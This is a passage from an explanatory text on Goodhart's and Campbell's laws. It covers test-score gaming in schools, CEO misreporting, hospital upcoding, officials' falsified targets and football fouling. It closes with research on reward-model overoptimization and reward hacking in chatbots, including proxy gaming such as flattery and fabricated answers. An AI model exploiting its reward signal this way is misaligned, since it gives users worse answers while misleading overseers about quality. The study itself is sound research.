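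Raising the pass rate by exempting pupils was much easier for a school near the top. Schools at risk of the lowest rating averaged 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56% had passed eighth-grade mathematics. Schools close to the Recognized rating averaged 114, and 84% had passed. A school with 200 pupils, a pass rate of 38% and a target of 40% would have to exempt 10 failing pupils. A school with 100 pupils, a pass rate of 78% and a target of 80% would have to exempt 3. If the first school's pass rate were 30%, it would have to exempt 50, and teaching the pupils might well be easier.

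Deming and colleagues conclude that schools responded in whichever way was easiest, and two of their other results support this. Schools seeking the Recognized rating exempted more pupils when fewer had failed earlier exams. In schools threatened with the lowest rating, pupils gained more in larger year groups and where more of them had failed, which were the conditions that made it hardest to avoid the rating by exempting pupils.

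A school at risk of the lowest rating faced possible layoffs, new leadership or closure, while one that earned a high rating gained prestige and up to $5,000. The threatened schools probably had more at stake, yet they improved while the others gamed, which doesn't fit the share claim. But the two kinds of school also differed in size, poverty and earlier results, so this isn't evidence that bigger threats lead to better teaching.

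Deming and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between schools with a low, middling or high risk of the lowest rating. All of these schools faced the same penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how schools respond to a larger one. A school that is almost certain to fail may also have given up, so it could feel less pressure than one with an even chance.

### Comparing whole states

Researchers have also ranked American states by how strongly they held schools to account and compared the rankings with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Schools face no rewards or penalties based on this national test, so it is a better guide to learning than a state's own exam.

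Carnoy and Loeb (2002) scored states from 0 to 5 on their policies for testing, rewarding and sanctioning schools, and found that states with stronger accountability made larger gains in eighth-grade mathematics. Nichols, Glass and Berliner (2012), in *High-stakes Testing and Student Achievement*, are much less optimistic and argue that laws are a poor guide to the pressure teachers feel. For an earlier study, they had compiled a portfolio of legislation, official reports and newspaper articles for each of 25 states, and asked 300 graduate students to compare two states each. These comparisons produced an index of pressure that ranged from 0.54 for Kentucky to 4.78 for Texas.

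In the earlier study, pressure was linked to gains in fourth-grade maths, only slightly to gains in eighth-grade maths, and not to gains in reading. With data up to 2009, the links were again stronger for fourth-grade maths than for reading. Nichols and colleagues suspect that a gain confined mostly to one subject and age reflects vigorous test preparation. They also point out that national maths scores rose more slowly from 2003 to 2009, after the federal No Child Left Behind Act had extended high-stakes testing to every state, than from 2000 to 2003.

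The studies disagree partly because their indexes measure different things. A state can pass strict laws that schools hardly notice, and newspapers can report great distress over a mild policy. Kentucky had the lowest pressure rating in 2004, yet researchers in the 1990s had found that scores there rose much more on a high-stakes test than on a low-stakes one. Either the pressure had eased by 2004 or the index missed some of it. Newspapers may also write more about testing in states where schools are doing badly, in which case poor results would raise the pressure rating.

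The studies also cover different years and ages. Carnoy and Loeb looked at the late 1990s, when only some states had accountability systems, while the later data come from a period when federal law required them in every state.

The two studies agree more on mathematics than their conclusions suggest, since both find some link between stronger accountability and higher national scores. This is modest evidence against the reversal claim in mathematics, at least within the range of pressure that American states applied. But the states are few and differ in too many ways for a correlation to settle the matter. Testing the share claim with either index would also require each state's gain on its own test.

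### When New York stopped marking its own exams

Pupils in New York State take the Regents Examinations to graduate from high school. Until 2012, teachers marked the exams of pupils at their own school. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.6 million of these exams in New York City from 2004 to 2010. The pass mark was 55 or 65, depending on the year a pupil started high school and the diploma they wanted.

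Scores should form a smooth curve, but there were too few just below each pass mark and too many at or just above it. Dee and colleagues estimated the expected curve from scores further from the pass marks and compared it with the actual scores. They estimate that teachers inflated 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all core exams.

Teachers seem to have done more than correct mistakes when they re-marked maths and science exams, which schools had to do for scores between 60 and 64. Corrections would sometimes lower a score, and would not so often stop exactly at the pass mark of 65. In English, one extra essay point usually added four points to the final score, so a pupil on 61 could pass with one extra essay point while a pupil on 60 needed two. Teachers seem to have inflated scores of 60 less often, which suggests they were aiming for the pass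 mark.

Higher stakes for schools and teachers don't explain the inflation:

| Comparison | Near-miss scores inflated |
|---|---|
| 2001–2002, before federal and city accountability | 60.0% |
| 2008–2010, after both | 42.4% |
| Schools that missed federal targets | 44.1% |
| Schools that met them | 43.8% |
| Schools the city graded D or F | 43.4% |
| Schools the city graded A or B | 42.1% |
| Schools in a randomized staff bonus scheme | 41.3% |
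| Comparison schools in that experiment | 44.2% |

The bonus scheme offered schools up to $3,000 for each unionized staff member, partly for exam pass rates. It is the best of these comparisons because the participating schools were chosen at random. Score inflation was slightly lower where staff could earn the bonus. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers often inflated scores to help pupils, and that the practice had become a cultural norm. It persisted more where the same teachers remained, even in comparisons between subjects within a single school.

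However, the pupils' own stakes may have mattered too. As the state phased out the diploma that required only 55, inflation shrank at 55 and grew at 65. There are also small spikes at 75 and 85, cutoffs that some colleges use for admission or course credit but that matter to fewer pupils. The same teachers marked these exams, so they seem to have responded to how much each cutoff was worth to the pupil, though the re-marking rule also gave them an extra opportunity just below 65. Dee and colleagues found that teachers also inflated 37% of near-miss scores on optional exams, and argue from this that helping pupils graduate was not the main motive. But those exams counted towards a more prestigious diploma, so pupils still had something to gain.

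The inflation ended when the marking changed. In early 2011 newspapers exposed the practice, and the state banned schools from re-marking exams that fell just short. In 2012 some schools tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools marked the papers, and the whole city adopted it in 2013.

| June exams, near-miss scores inflated at 65 | Schools that tried central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
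|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011, re-marking banned | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, central marking in the first group only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | none detected | none detected |

The fall in 2011 can't be credited to the ban alone, because teachers had also just learned that newspapers and officials could detect inflation. The comparison in 2012 is cleaner because both groups of schools had experienced the scandal and followed the same ban, and there was no sign that the city had picked unusual schools for the trial. The remaining inflation disappeared only where teachers no longer marked their own school's exams. Since no school marked centrally under the old rules, it is unclear whether central marking would have been enough without the ban.

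Inflating a pupil's score raised their chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered their chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10. After the reforms, pupils who would previously have got a pass they hadn't earned had to study and retake the exam. The proportion of pupils near the pass mark who reached at least 75 within two years rose by almost 4 percentage points. Ending the gaming therefore led to some genuine improvement, but it also meant that some pupils missed out on diplomas.

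Romania made a similar change after a cheating scandal in 2010. The American Economic Association's *Who wins when school systems eliminate corruption?* describes how the government introduced harsher punishments for teachers who took bribes and put cameras in exam centres. Dee and colleagues report that a study of this campaign found much less fraud but also fewer poor students reaching college. Because the government changed the punishments as well as the monitoring, Romania offers weaker evidence about the effect of reducing opportunities to cheat than New York's trial of central marking does.

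### Stakes, opportunity and Campbell's law

The Chicago results are close to what Campbell predicted. Cheating rose in the classrooms with the most to lose after the district gave the test more weight in its decisions. The New York results fit his wording less well. Officials added federal targets, city grades and staff bonuses to an exam that already decided who graduated, and score inflation did not rise. This supports the weaker claim that using an indicator corrupts it, but not the claim that corruption grows with each further use.

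One possible explanation is that the extra stakes in New York fell on people who were already inflating scores for another reason, such as kindness to a struggling pupil, and who didn't need a bonus to do it. Campbell's "more use" therefore has to mean more use that matters to whoever can change the number. In Mexico, pupils had a new reason to copy when they were paid, but not when only their teachers were.

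In these studies, opportunity affected cheating at least as much as stakes did. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating was 65% less likely in Chicago classrooms that combined several grades, where a teacher would have had to work with two different tests. It was over 50% more likely where teachers gave the test to their own pupils. Teachers normally did this only in third grade, so part of the difference may be due to the pupils' age. Relative to the baseline, these effects are about as large as the rise in cheating in weak classrooms after 1996. In New York, changing who marked the papers removed the remaining score inflation, even though the exams still decided who graduated.

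These comparisons can't show whether stakes or opportunity generally matters more, because a staff bonus and a change of examiner can't be measured in the same unit. Each one's effect also depends on the other. A larger bonus gives a teacher no way to alter the answers if somebody else marks the exam, and leaving the answer sheets with the teacher does little harm if nothing depends on the score.

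An authority that raises the stakes can prevent some cheating by having test papers marked centrally. But score gains may still not all reflect genuine improvement, because schools can move weak pupils into an exempt category, as some did in Texas, or spend the spring on practice tests.

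## Evidence from executive pay, hospitals, officials' targets and football

Companies differ widely in how much of a chief executive's (CEO's) wealth depends on the share price, so researchers can compare many levels of stakes across thousands of firms. The share price partly follows reported earnings, which a CEO can raise by running the business better or by *misreporting*, which covers anything from slanted estimates to fraud. Reported earnings are the measure here, and the true quality is what the business really earns.

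### The link between pay and misreporting

Reported earnings include *accruals*, the part of profit that does not match cash received or paid that year. A firm that sells on credit has to estimate how many customers will never pay, and a firm that buys a machine has to decide how many years to spread its cost over. An optimistic estimate raises this year's profit and usually lowers a later year's.

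In *CEO incentives and earnings management*, Bergstresser and Philippon (2006) divided the dollars a CEO would gain from a 1% rise in the share price by the sum of that gain, salary and bonus. A CEO with $20 million in shares and options and $800,000 in salary and bonus would gain $200,000, so the ratio would be 20%. In firms with assets under $1 billion, accruals were larger by 2% of assets at a ratio of 34.5% (the 75th percentile) than at 8.3% (the 25th percentile), after allowing for the firm's size, age, industry and growth prospects. Accruals in these firms averaged about 9% of assets. In larger firms, the same difference in the ratio was associated with accruals larger by only about 0.4% of assets.

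CEOs also exercised more options in years of very high accruals. Xerox's CEO exercised over $20 million of options between 1997 and 2001, and the company later had to cut its reported profits for those years by $1.4 billion.

Accruals can be large for honest reasons, so other researchers count *restatements*, in which a firm corrects accounts it has already published. Kedia (2003), in *Do Executive Stock Options Generate Incentives for Earnings Management?*, ranked firms by how many options they granted to top executives. The share of firms that restated was more than twice as high in the top fifth as in the bottom fifth. Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007), in *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, found that misstatements were much more likely when the CEO had very large holdings of options that were already profitable to exercise.

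These results support the amount claim, since misreporting rises with the stakes. But Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, found the link only for options. Misreporting was not significantly related to how much the CEO stood to gain from shares, restricted stock, long-term payouts, or salary and bonus. They argue that options limit the CEO's loss if somebody discovers the misreporting. If the price falls from $50 to $20, the owner of a share loses $30, but an option to buy at $50 can't be worth less than nothing.

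### Why other studies find no link

Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006), in *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, compared firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused of fraud between 1996 and 2003 with two groups of firms it had not accused. They measured executives' incentives in several ways and found no consistent link with fraud.

In *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) counted ten earlier studies. Eight found some positive link between equity incentives and irregularities, but they disagreed about which part of pay was responsible. Some studies with largely overlapping data reached opposite conclusions.

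Most of this research started with firms caught misreporting and compared each with a firm of similar size in the same industry that had not been caught. Armstrong and colleagues started with pay instead, using the firm's size, risk, growth prospects, board and other features to predict how strong each CEO's incentives would be. They then paired CEOs with similar predictions whose actual incentives ranked in different fifths. This gave 4,559 pairs for 2001–2005.

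Before the matching, lawsuits and SEC enforcement actions were slightly more common where incentives were stronger. After it, no positive link remained, and some comparisons went the other way:

| Comparison within pairs | Cases at firms with stronger incentives | Cases at firms with weaker incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements a year later, incentives one fifth apart | 119 | 153 |
| Restatements a year later, top fifth against the next | 31 | 55 |
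| SEC enforcement in the same year, top fifth against the next | 9 | 29 |

Larger firms and firms with better growth prospects give their CEOs more equity. If these firms also attract more lawsuits and investigations, that would explain the link found before matching.

The result for restatements in the top fifth is fragile. It would stop being statistically significant if a trait the researchers couldn't see, such as a CEO's appetite for risk, multiplied the odds that one firm in a pair was the low-incentive one by 1.37. For the SEC result, the factor would have to be 6.26. Because similar firms pay their CEOs in similar ways, 72% of the pairs were in adjacent fifths and fewer than 5% were three or more fifths apart. The study is therefore a much better test of modest differences in stakes than of very large ones.

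The results also depend on the period studied. When Armstrong and colleagues applied their method to the earlier fraud cases that Erickson and colleagues had studied, they found more enforcement actions where incentives were strongest. Their main data come from years when American regulators were tightening the rules on company accounts, so CEOs may have had less opportunity to misreport, or more fear of being caught.

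### How much the CEO could lose

Larger holdings can discourage misreporting as well as encourage it, because the CEO loses more if it is discovered. *The Relation Between Equity Incentives and Misreporting* (Armstrong, Larcker and colleagues, 2013) cites estimates that a firm loses 38% of its market value on average as a result of SEC enforcement. The paper therefore separates two features of a CEO's holdings. *Delta* is how much the holdings gain when the share price rises by 1%. *Vega* is how much they gain when the share price becomes more volatile.

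Suppose two CEOs each hold options on a share that trades at $50. The first can buy at $10 and the second at $50. Misreporting has an even chance of raising the price to $60 or, if discovered, lowering it to $35. Each of the first CEO's options would then be worth $10 more or $15 less when exercised, an average loss of $2.50. Each of the second CEO's options would gain $10 or nothing, an average gain of $5. The first CEO's options have the higher delta, but only the second CEO gains on average from misreporting.

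The 2013 study reproduced the earlier disagreement in one dataset. Delta was linked to misreporting in ordinary regressions but not in matched pairs. Vega was linked to misreporting with both methods, and when the researchers included both features, delta had no additional link to misreporting. CEOs with high delta had seemed more likely to misreport because they also tended to have high vega. The link with vega also held when the researchers compared the same firm at different times.

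This complicates the claim that larger stakes lead to more gaming, because stakes include losses as well as gains. If a CEO's potential gains and losses both double, the stakes are higher, but the CEO doesn't necessarily have a stronger reason to cheat. That reason does become stronger if the CEO keeps the gains but is protected from the losses.

Even the result on vega is disputed. In Duke University's *Risk Taking Incentives and Earnings Management* (2020), Michael Mayberry, Hyun Jong Park and Tian Xu summarize their own research. They reproduced the link, but it disappeared when they controlled more thoroughly for growth opportunities and for how hard the firm is to monitor. Boards grant more options when a firm is growing quickly or is hard to monitor, and both conditions also make misreporting more attractive. Executives who like risk may also choose firms that pay in options, and might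 misreport however they were paid.

### Misreporting that never comes to light

Studies that rely on restatements or enforcement can count only the cases that somebody found or admitted. *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) indicates how many they miss. It covers *backdating*, in which a firm pretends to have granted options on an earlier day when the share price was lower. Researchers identified firms that had, with 95% probability, materially misstated their earnings this way. Only 11.5% of them later restated. The firms that restated were larger and had more independent boards.

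Suppose 10% of firms with weak incentives misreport and a fifth of those restate their accounts, so 2% of the group restates. If 15% of firms with strong incentives misreport but only a tenth of those restate, 1.5% of that group restates. A researcher comparing restatement rates would conclude that stronger incentives reduce misreporting, even though they raised it by half. Armstrong and colleagues' 2010 study matched firms on many features of their boards, which makes such a large difference in the share of misreporting firms that restate less likely in their data.

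The risk of detection also seems to affect behaviour. Jayaraman and Milbourn (2015), in *CEO Equity Incentives and Financial Misreporting*, found a link between CEOs' equity and misreporting only where the auditor lacked expertise in the firm's industry. Firms with an expert auditor gave their CEOs 14% more equity incentives. Better auditing may therefore let a firm raise the stakes without more gaming, as the earlier model of steep penalties would suggest.

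### A rule change that cut option pay

An accounting reform in the United States comes closer to an experiment. Until 2005 most firms could grant options without recording any expense. A new standard, FAS 123R, then required them to deduct the options' estimated value from profits. Nienhaus (2021), in *Executive equity incentives and opportunistic manager behavior*, found that options fell from 47% to 29% of CEO pay at the affected firms. The comparison firms had either granted their CEOs no options before the reform or already chosen to record the expense.

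Nienhaus counted how often firms met analysts' earnings forecasts exactly or beat them by at most one cent a share. Some firms do this through luck or good planning, but an unusually large number of such narrow successes suggests that managers are adjusting earnings to reach the forecasts. After the reform, the probability of a narrow success fell by 14–20 percentage points at the affected firms relative to the comparison firms in the main estimates, and by 11 points in a simpler linear model. The two groups had followed similar trends until 2003 and began to converge in 2004, when firms already knew the rule was coming.

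Nienhaus also reports that the effect was significantly stronger, by 27 points, where the new rule was expected to cost more. This overstates the dose-response evidence, because the same regression links high option costs in themselves to a 23-point rise after the reform. Adding the coefficients gives a fall of about 10 points at the harder-hit firms and 5 at the others, a modest difference in the direction the amount claim predicts.

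The affected firms cut back on abnormal asset sales and on manipulating the level or timing of their sales. Nienhaus found no sign that accruals explained the narrow successes. This may explain why Mayberry, Park and Xu, who studied accruals, restatements and fraud, found no effect from the same reform. A CEO who uses a discount to bring forward a sale breaks no accounting rule, so the size of the reward may matter more for that decision than for whether to commit fraud. The stakes could therefore affect legal gaming even where they have little effect on cheating, though neither study tests this directly.

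The reform also bears on the share claim, because if options had led CEOs to run their firms much better, cutting them should have hurt performance. Return on assets showed no clear change relative to the comparison firms, though the estimate can't rule out a fall of up to about one percentage point, against an average return of 11%. Sales growth and market value didn't change noticeably either. So cutting the stakes reduced gaming with no visible loss of genuine improvement, which is what one would expect if gaming responds more strongly to stakes than genuine improvement does.

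This is the best evidence for the share claim in the research on executive pay, but it isn't strong. Return on assets is calculated from the accounts that managers were manipulating, three years may be too short for worse management to show, and the comparison group had only 70 firms. The news report *How do financial incentives for CEOs affect business outcomes?* offers similar evidence from a systematic review, in which bonuses had a minimal effect on business outcomes and stock options had none.

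The finding most relevant to the reversal claim comes from Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2014). *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* found that firms cut real investment when their CEO's shares and options were about to *vest*, meaning that the CEO would become free to sell or exercise them. Lower spending raises this year's profit, but if the projects were worth having, it makes the firm poorer later. Some of the cuts could have been sensible, however, and a fall in investment is only an indirect sign of a fall in true quality. Edmans and colleagues stress that short-termism depends on how much a CEO gains from a high share price in the near term, not on the size of the CEO's total holdings. Two CEOs with equal stakes could therefore behave quite differently if one can sell in March and the other has to wait five years.

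### Hospital bills and emergency waits

Researchers can see gaming and improvement more clearly in hospitals, because they can compare what a hospital writes on the bill with the care it gives. Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, pays hospitals a fixed price for each admission according to the diagnosis. Many diagnoses have two versions, and the one with complications pays more. Until 1988, patients aged 70 and over automatically went into the higher-paid version. When the government dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices, the price gap between the two versions widened, by much more for some diagnoses than for others.

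Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, studied this reform, which substantially changed prices for 43% of Medicare admissions. Hospitals moved patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did this most. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with the diagnoses that now paid better, or gave them more intensive or better care.

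Because the size of the reward varied between diagnoses, this is evidence that higher stakes increase the amount of gaming. Nearly all of the measured response was gaming, but the result doesn't show that gaming's share grows with the stakes. If improvement was close to zero at every price, that share was already near 100% for small price changes and had no room to rise. Hospitals also had an unusually easy way to game, since writing "with complications" on a form takes far less work than improving the care of everyone with pneumonia.

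England's four-hour target for emergency departments had a much better outcome. The government pressed hospitals hard to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), found a large cluster of patients leaving just before the limit. They estimated how long these patients would otherwise have waited, using much the same method as the study of New York's exam scores.

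Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by roughly 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14%. Doctors also admitted more of them to wards, which ends the measured wait but is expensive and may not help the patient. After comparing patients by severity of illness and hospitals by crowding, Gruber and colleagues concluded that the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had probably saved the lives. Someone who looked only at the cluster of waits ending just before four hours might have mistaken the whole response for gaming.

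This is good evidence against the idea that a high-stakes target must lower true quality. Waiting time itself mattered to patients, so even managers who cared only about the target had to do something useful to meet it. Medicare's diagnosis codes had no such connection with health. The English study doesn't compare stronger and weaker penalties, though, so it can't show whether harsher penalties would have saved more lives or mainly increased admissions.

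### Chinese officials' targets

In 2004 China's central government gave each province yearly ceilings for accidental deaths, and exceeding one could hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, found that reported deaths were often just below the ceiling and rarely just above it. Accidents don't stop when a province reaches its ceiling, so officials were probably hiding deaths or moving them into categories that didn't count.

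Some provinces also passed the pressure on to city officials by tying their promotion to safety, and reported deaths fell further in these provinces. The cities may have made their roads and mines safer, but they also had more reason to hide deaths. Checking the reported figures against an independent count, such as one from hospital or burial records, could show how much of the fall was real.

Researchers did get something close to an independent record for air pollution. Local officials used to help collect the readings by which their superiors judged them, until the central government installed monitors that sent data automatically. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and just after each city made the change. Reported levels of PM10, a kind of fine dust, rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher. The cities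 switched on different dates, and the air can't have become that much dirtier overnight in each one just as it switched. If the automatic readings are right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the dust (35 parts in every 135).

People also searched online more for face masks and air filters after the change, which suggests that the false readings had led them to protect themselves too little. These findings are direct evidence that a measure had become a poor guide to true quality while officials' careers depended on it. But the change reduced the opportunity for gaming, not the stakes, as when New York's schools stopped marking their own exams, so it doesn't show that the readings would have been more accurate if promotion had depended on them less.

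### Three points for a win

Football leagues used to award two points for a win and one for a draw. In the 1990s they moved to three points for a win, hoping for more attacking play and more goals. The change doubled the gain from turning a draw into a win, from one point to two. But it also doubled the loss from letting in an equalizer, which gave teams twice the reward for protecting a lead.

In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2005), Garicano and Palacios-Huerta compared Spanish teams before and after the change, using the same teams' matches in a knockout cup, where points play no part, as a control. Teams attacked more in the league but also committed substantially more of what the study calls sabotage, such as fouls that stop an opponent from playing well. Teams in the lead brought on more defenders and scored less often. The overall number of goals did not change, and attendance fell.

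The amount claim holds here, since doubling the reward for winning brought more fouling. The share claim is harder to judge because attacks and fouls have no common unit, but the extra sabotage cancelled out any goals the extra attacking would have added. For spectators, the fall in attendance comes close to a reversal, though two levels of reward are too few to show where the peak was. A league is also a contest for rank, so a football team can climb the table by making its rivals worse, while a school can respond to a bonus only by changing its own results.

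## Overoptimization in machine learning

Machine-learning engineers can optimize for one measure at hundreds of different strengths and record the result each time, whereas a football league can try only a few reward schemes. Researchers have therefore been able to plot how true quality changes as optimization increases, including the point where it stops rising and starts to fall.

Many of these curves concern chatbots. A company wants its chatbot to give the answers people would prefer, but paying people to judge every answer would be slow and expensive. Instead, it pays them to compare a limited number of pairs of answers and trains a *reward model* to predict which answer they would pick. The reward model can then score any answer. Its score is the proxy, and what people want is the true quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the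 reward model as a lossy compression of human wishes, since a valid proof and a fabricated one might get the same score.

Engineers optimize for the score in two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the chatbot writes n answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score. The chatbot doesn't change. In *reinforcement learning*, engineers repeatedly adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

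To express how far either method has moved the chatbot from its starting point, researchers mostly use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

Here q(x) is the probability that the starting system gives answer x, p(x) is the probability after optimization, and the sum is over all possible answers. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and training raises this to 50% without changing anything else. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

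### The rise and fall of true quality

Engineers had often seen a system get worse as its proxy score improved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments were too expensive to collect at every step, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

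Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting system's score to zero. The gold score R followed two simple laws:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so R peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

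The table shows best-of-n sampling with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2, and an assumed proxy score gain of 1.2d. Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d, although a straight line did not fit them well.

| Answers sampled | Distance d | Gain in proxy | Gain in true quality | Share of proxy gain that isn't real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 33% |
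| 150 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.20 | 50% |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 58% |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.20 | 67% |
| 24 million | 4 | 4.8 | 0.80 | 83% |

True quality peaks at about 1,400 sampled answers, but the illusory share of the proxy gain grows from the start. Stopping at the peak would avoid the fall in true quality, but more than half of the proxy gain would still be illusory. The peak is also quite flat, since sampling 22,000 answers instead of 1,400 loses only 4% of the true gain.

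Gao and colleagues chose both laws because they fitted the data, without deriving them from a theory, so predicting new results is a better test than the fit itself. They settled on the best-of-n law using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment with up to 60,000, which extended the range from 6 nats to 10.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and later peaks. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while β fell steadily. A modest fall in β can shift the peak substantially, because the peak depends on β exponentially. If α is 0.9 and β falls from 0.3 to 0.225, the peak moves from d = 7.4 to d = 20, and its height rises from 2.2 to 4.5.

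More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not improve it. The size of the optimized model had little effect on where the gold score peaked.

Engineers often subtract a *KL penalty* from the score to keep a system close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

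The gold model is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that the experiment can't reveal. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) avoided this by counting correct answers to reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, best-of-n accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On the harder problems of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reversal therefore occurs with at least some proxies even when true quality is measured by whether answers are correct.

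### Why true quality falls instead of lagging behind

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain a fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero. Answers with a proxy score of s then have an average true quality of

s × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, answers scoring 4 have a true quality of 2 on average, and answers scoring 8 have a true quality of 4. On average, half of any gain in score is a gain in true quality, however strongly the score is optimized. With a noisier proxy that share is smaller, but true quality still rises with the score. This matches the example of the school with quadratic costs, where gaming grew in proportion to improvement.

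Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length. Optimization could then produce answers so long that more length no longer helps, but the proxy would still reward it.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A system has five possible answers:

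| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about the three answers that make up 96% of the system's output, and badly wrong about the other two. Anyone who checked it on ordinary answers would probably be satisfied. Best-of-n sampling gives these averages:

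| Answers sampled | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight samples, C wins more often than any other answer, but 100 samples nearly always include at least one D or E, which then wins. In another version, Wahi's proxy overrates the most common answer instead, and true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.18 with only two samples.

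Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable in the abstract, but the theorem also allows steady improvement.

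Another possible explanation is that the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A system that gives such answers 0.1% of the time raises its average score by at least 1, with a KL divergence from its starting point of only about 0.013 nats. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, giving such answers equally often would require a divergence of about 500 nats. A limit on KL divergence therefore prevents the system from raising its score this way when errors are normal, but does almost nothing to prevent it when they are heavy-tailed.

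Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for higher and higher scores eventually brings true quality back to its starting level, but not below it. If the error is independent and light-tailed, true quality keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found that the outcome depends on the tail.

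Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found little sign of them. In one model, the scores of 16,000 chatbot answers looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for unusually high-scoring strings of text. If a chatbot had used the highest-scoring one in 1% of its answers, its average score would have risen by only about 0.026, at a divergence of over 13 nats. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain Gao and colleagues' curves, unless their reward models had heavier tails than these two. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

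One of their examples shows how such dependence could matter. Suppose true quality has a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for answers with a true quality below −1 or above 1, but for those in between it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Answers that score at least 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score at least 4 average only 0.32, because answers with a true quality of 4 are so rare that most scores of 4 come from middling answers with large errors. At extreme scores, the average eventually climbs towards 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the very highest scores come from the best answers within the noisy range.

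True quality can fall even when the proxy has no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) gives a geometric explanation, which a simple case can illustrate. Suppose an answer can contain x units of accuracy and y units of polish, up to 3 units in total. True quality is 2x + y, and the proxy is x + 2y. Starting from zero, the proxy rises fastest if the system adds two units of polish for each unit of accuracy. Both measures rise until the answer is full, at x = 1 and y = 2, where the proxy is 5 and true quality is 4. After that, the system can raise the proxy only by replacing accuracy with polish. When no accuracy is left, the proxy has risen to 6 and true quality has fallen to 3.

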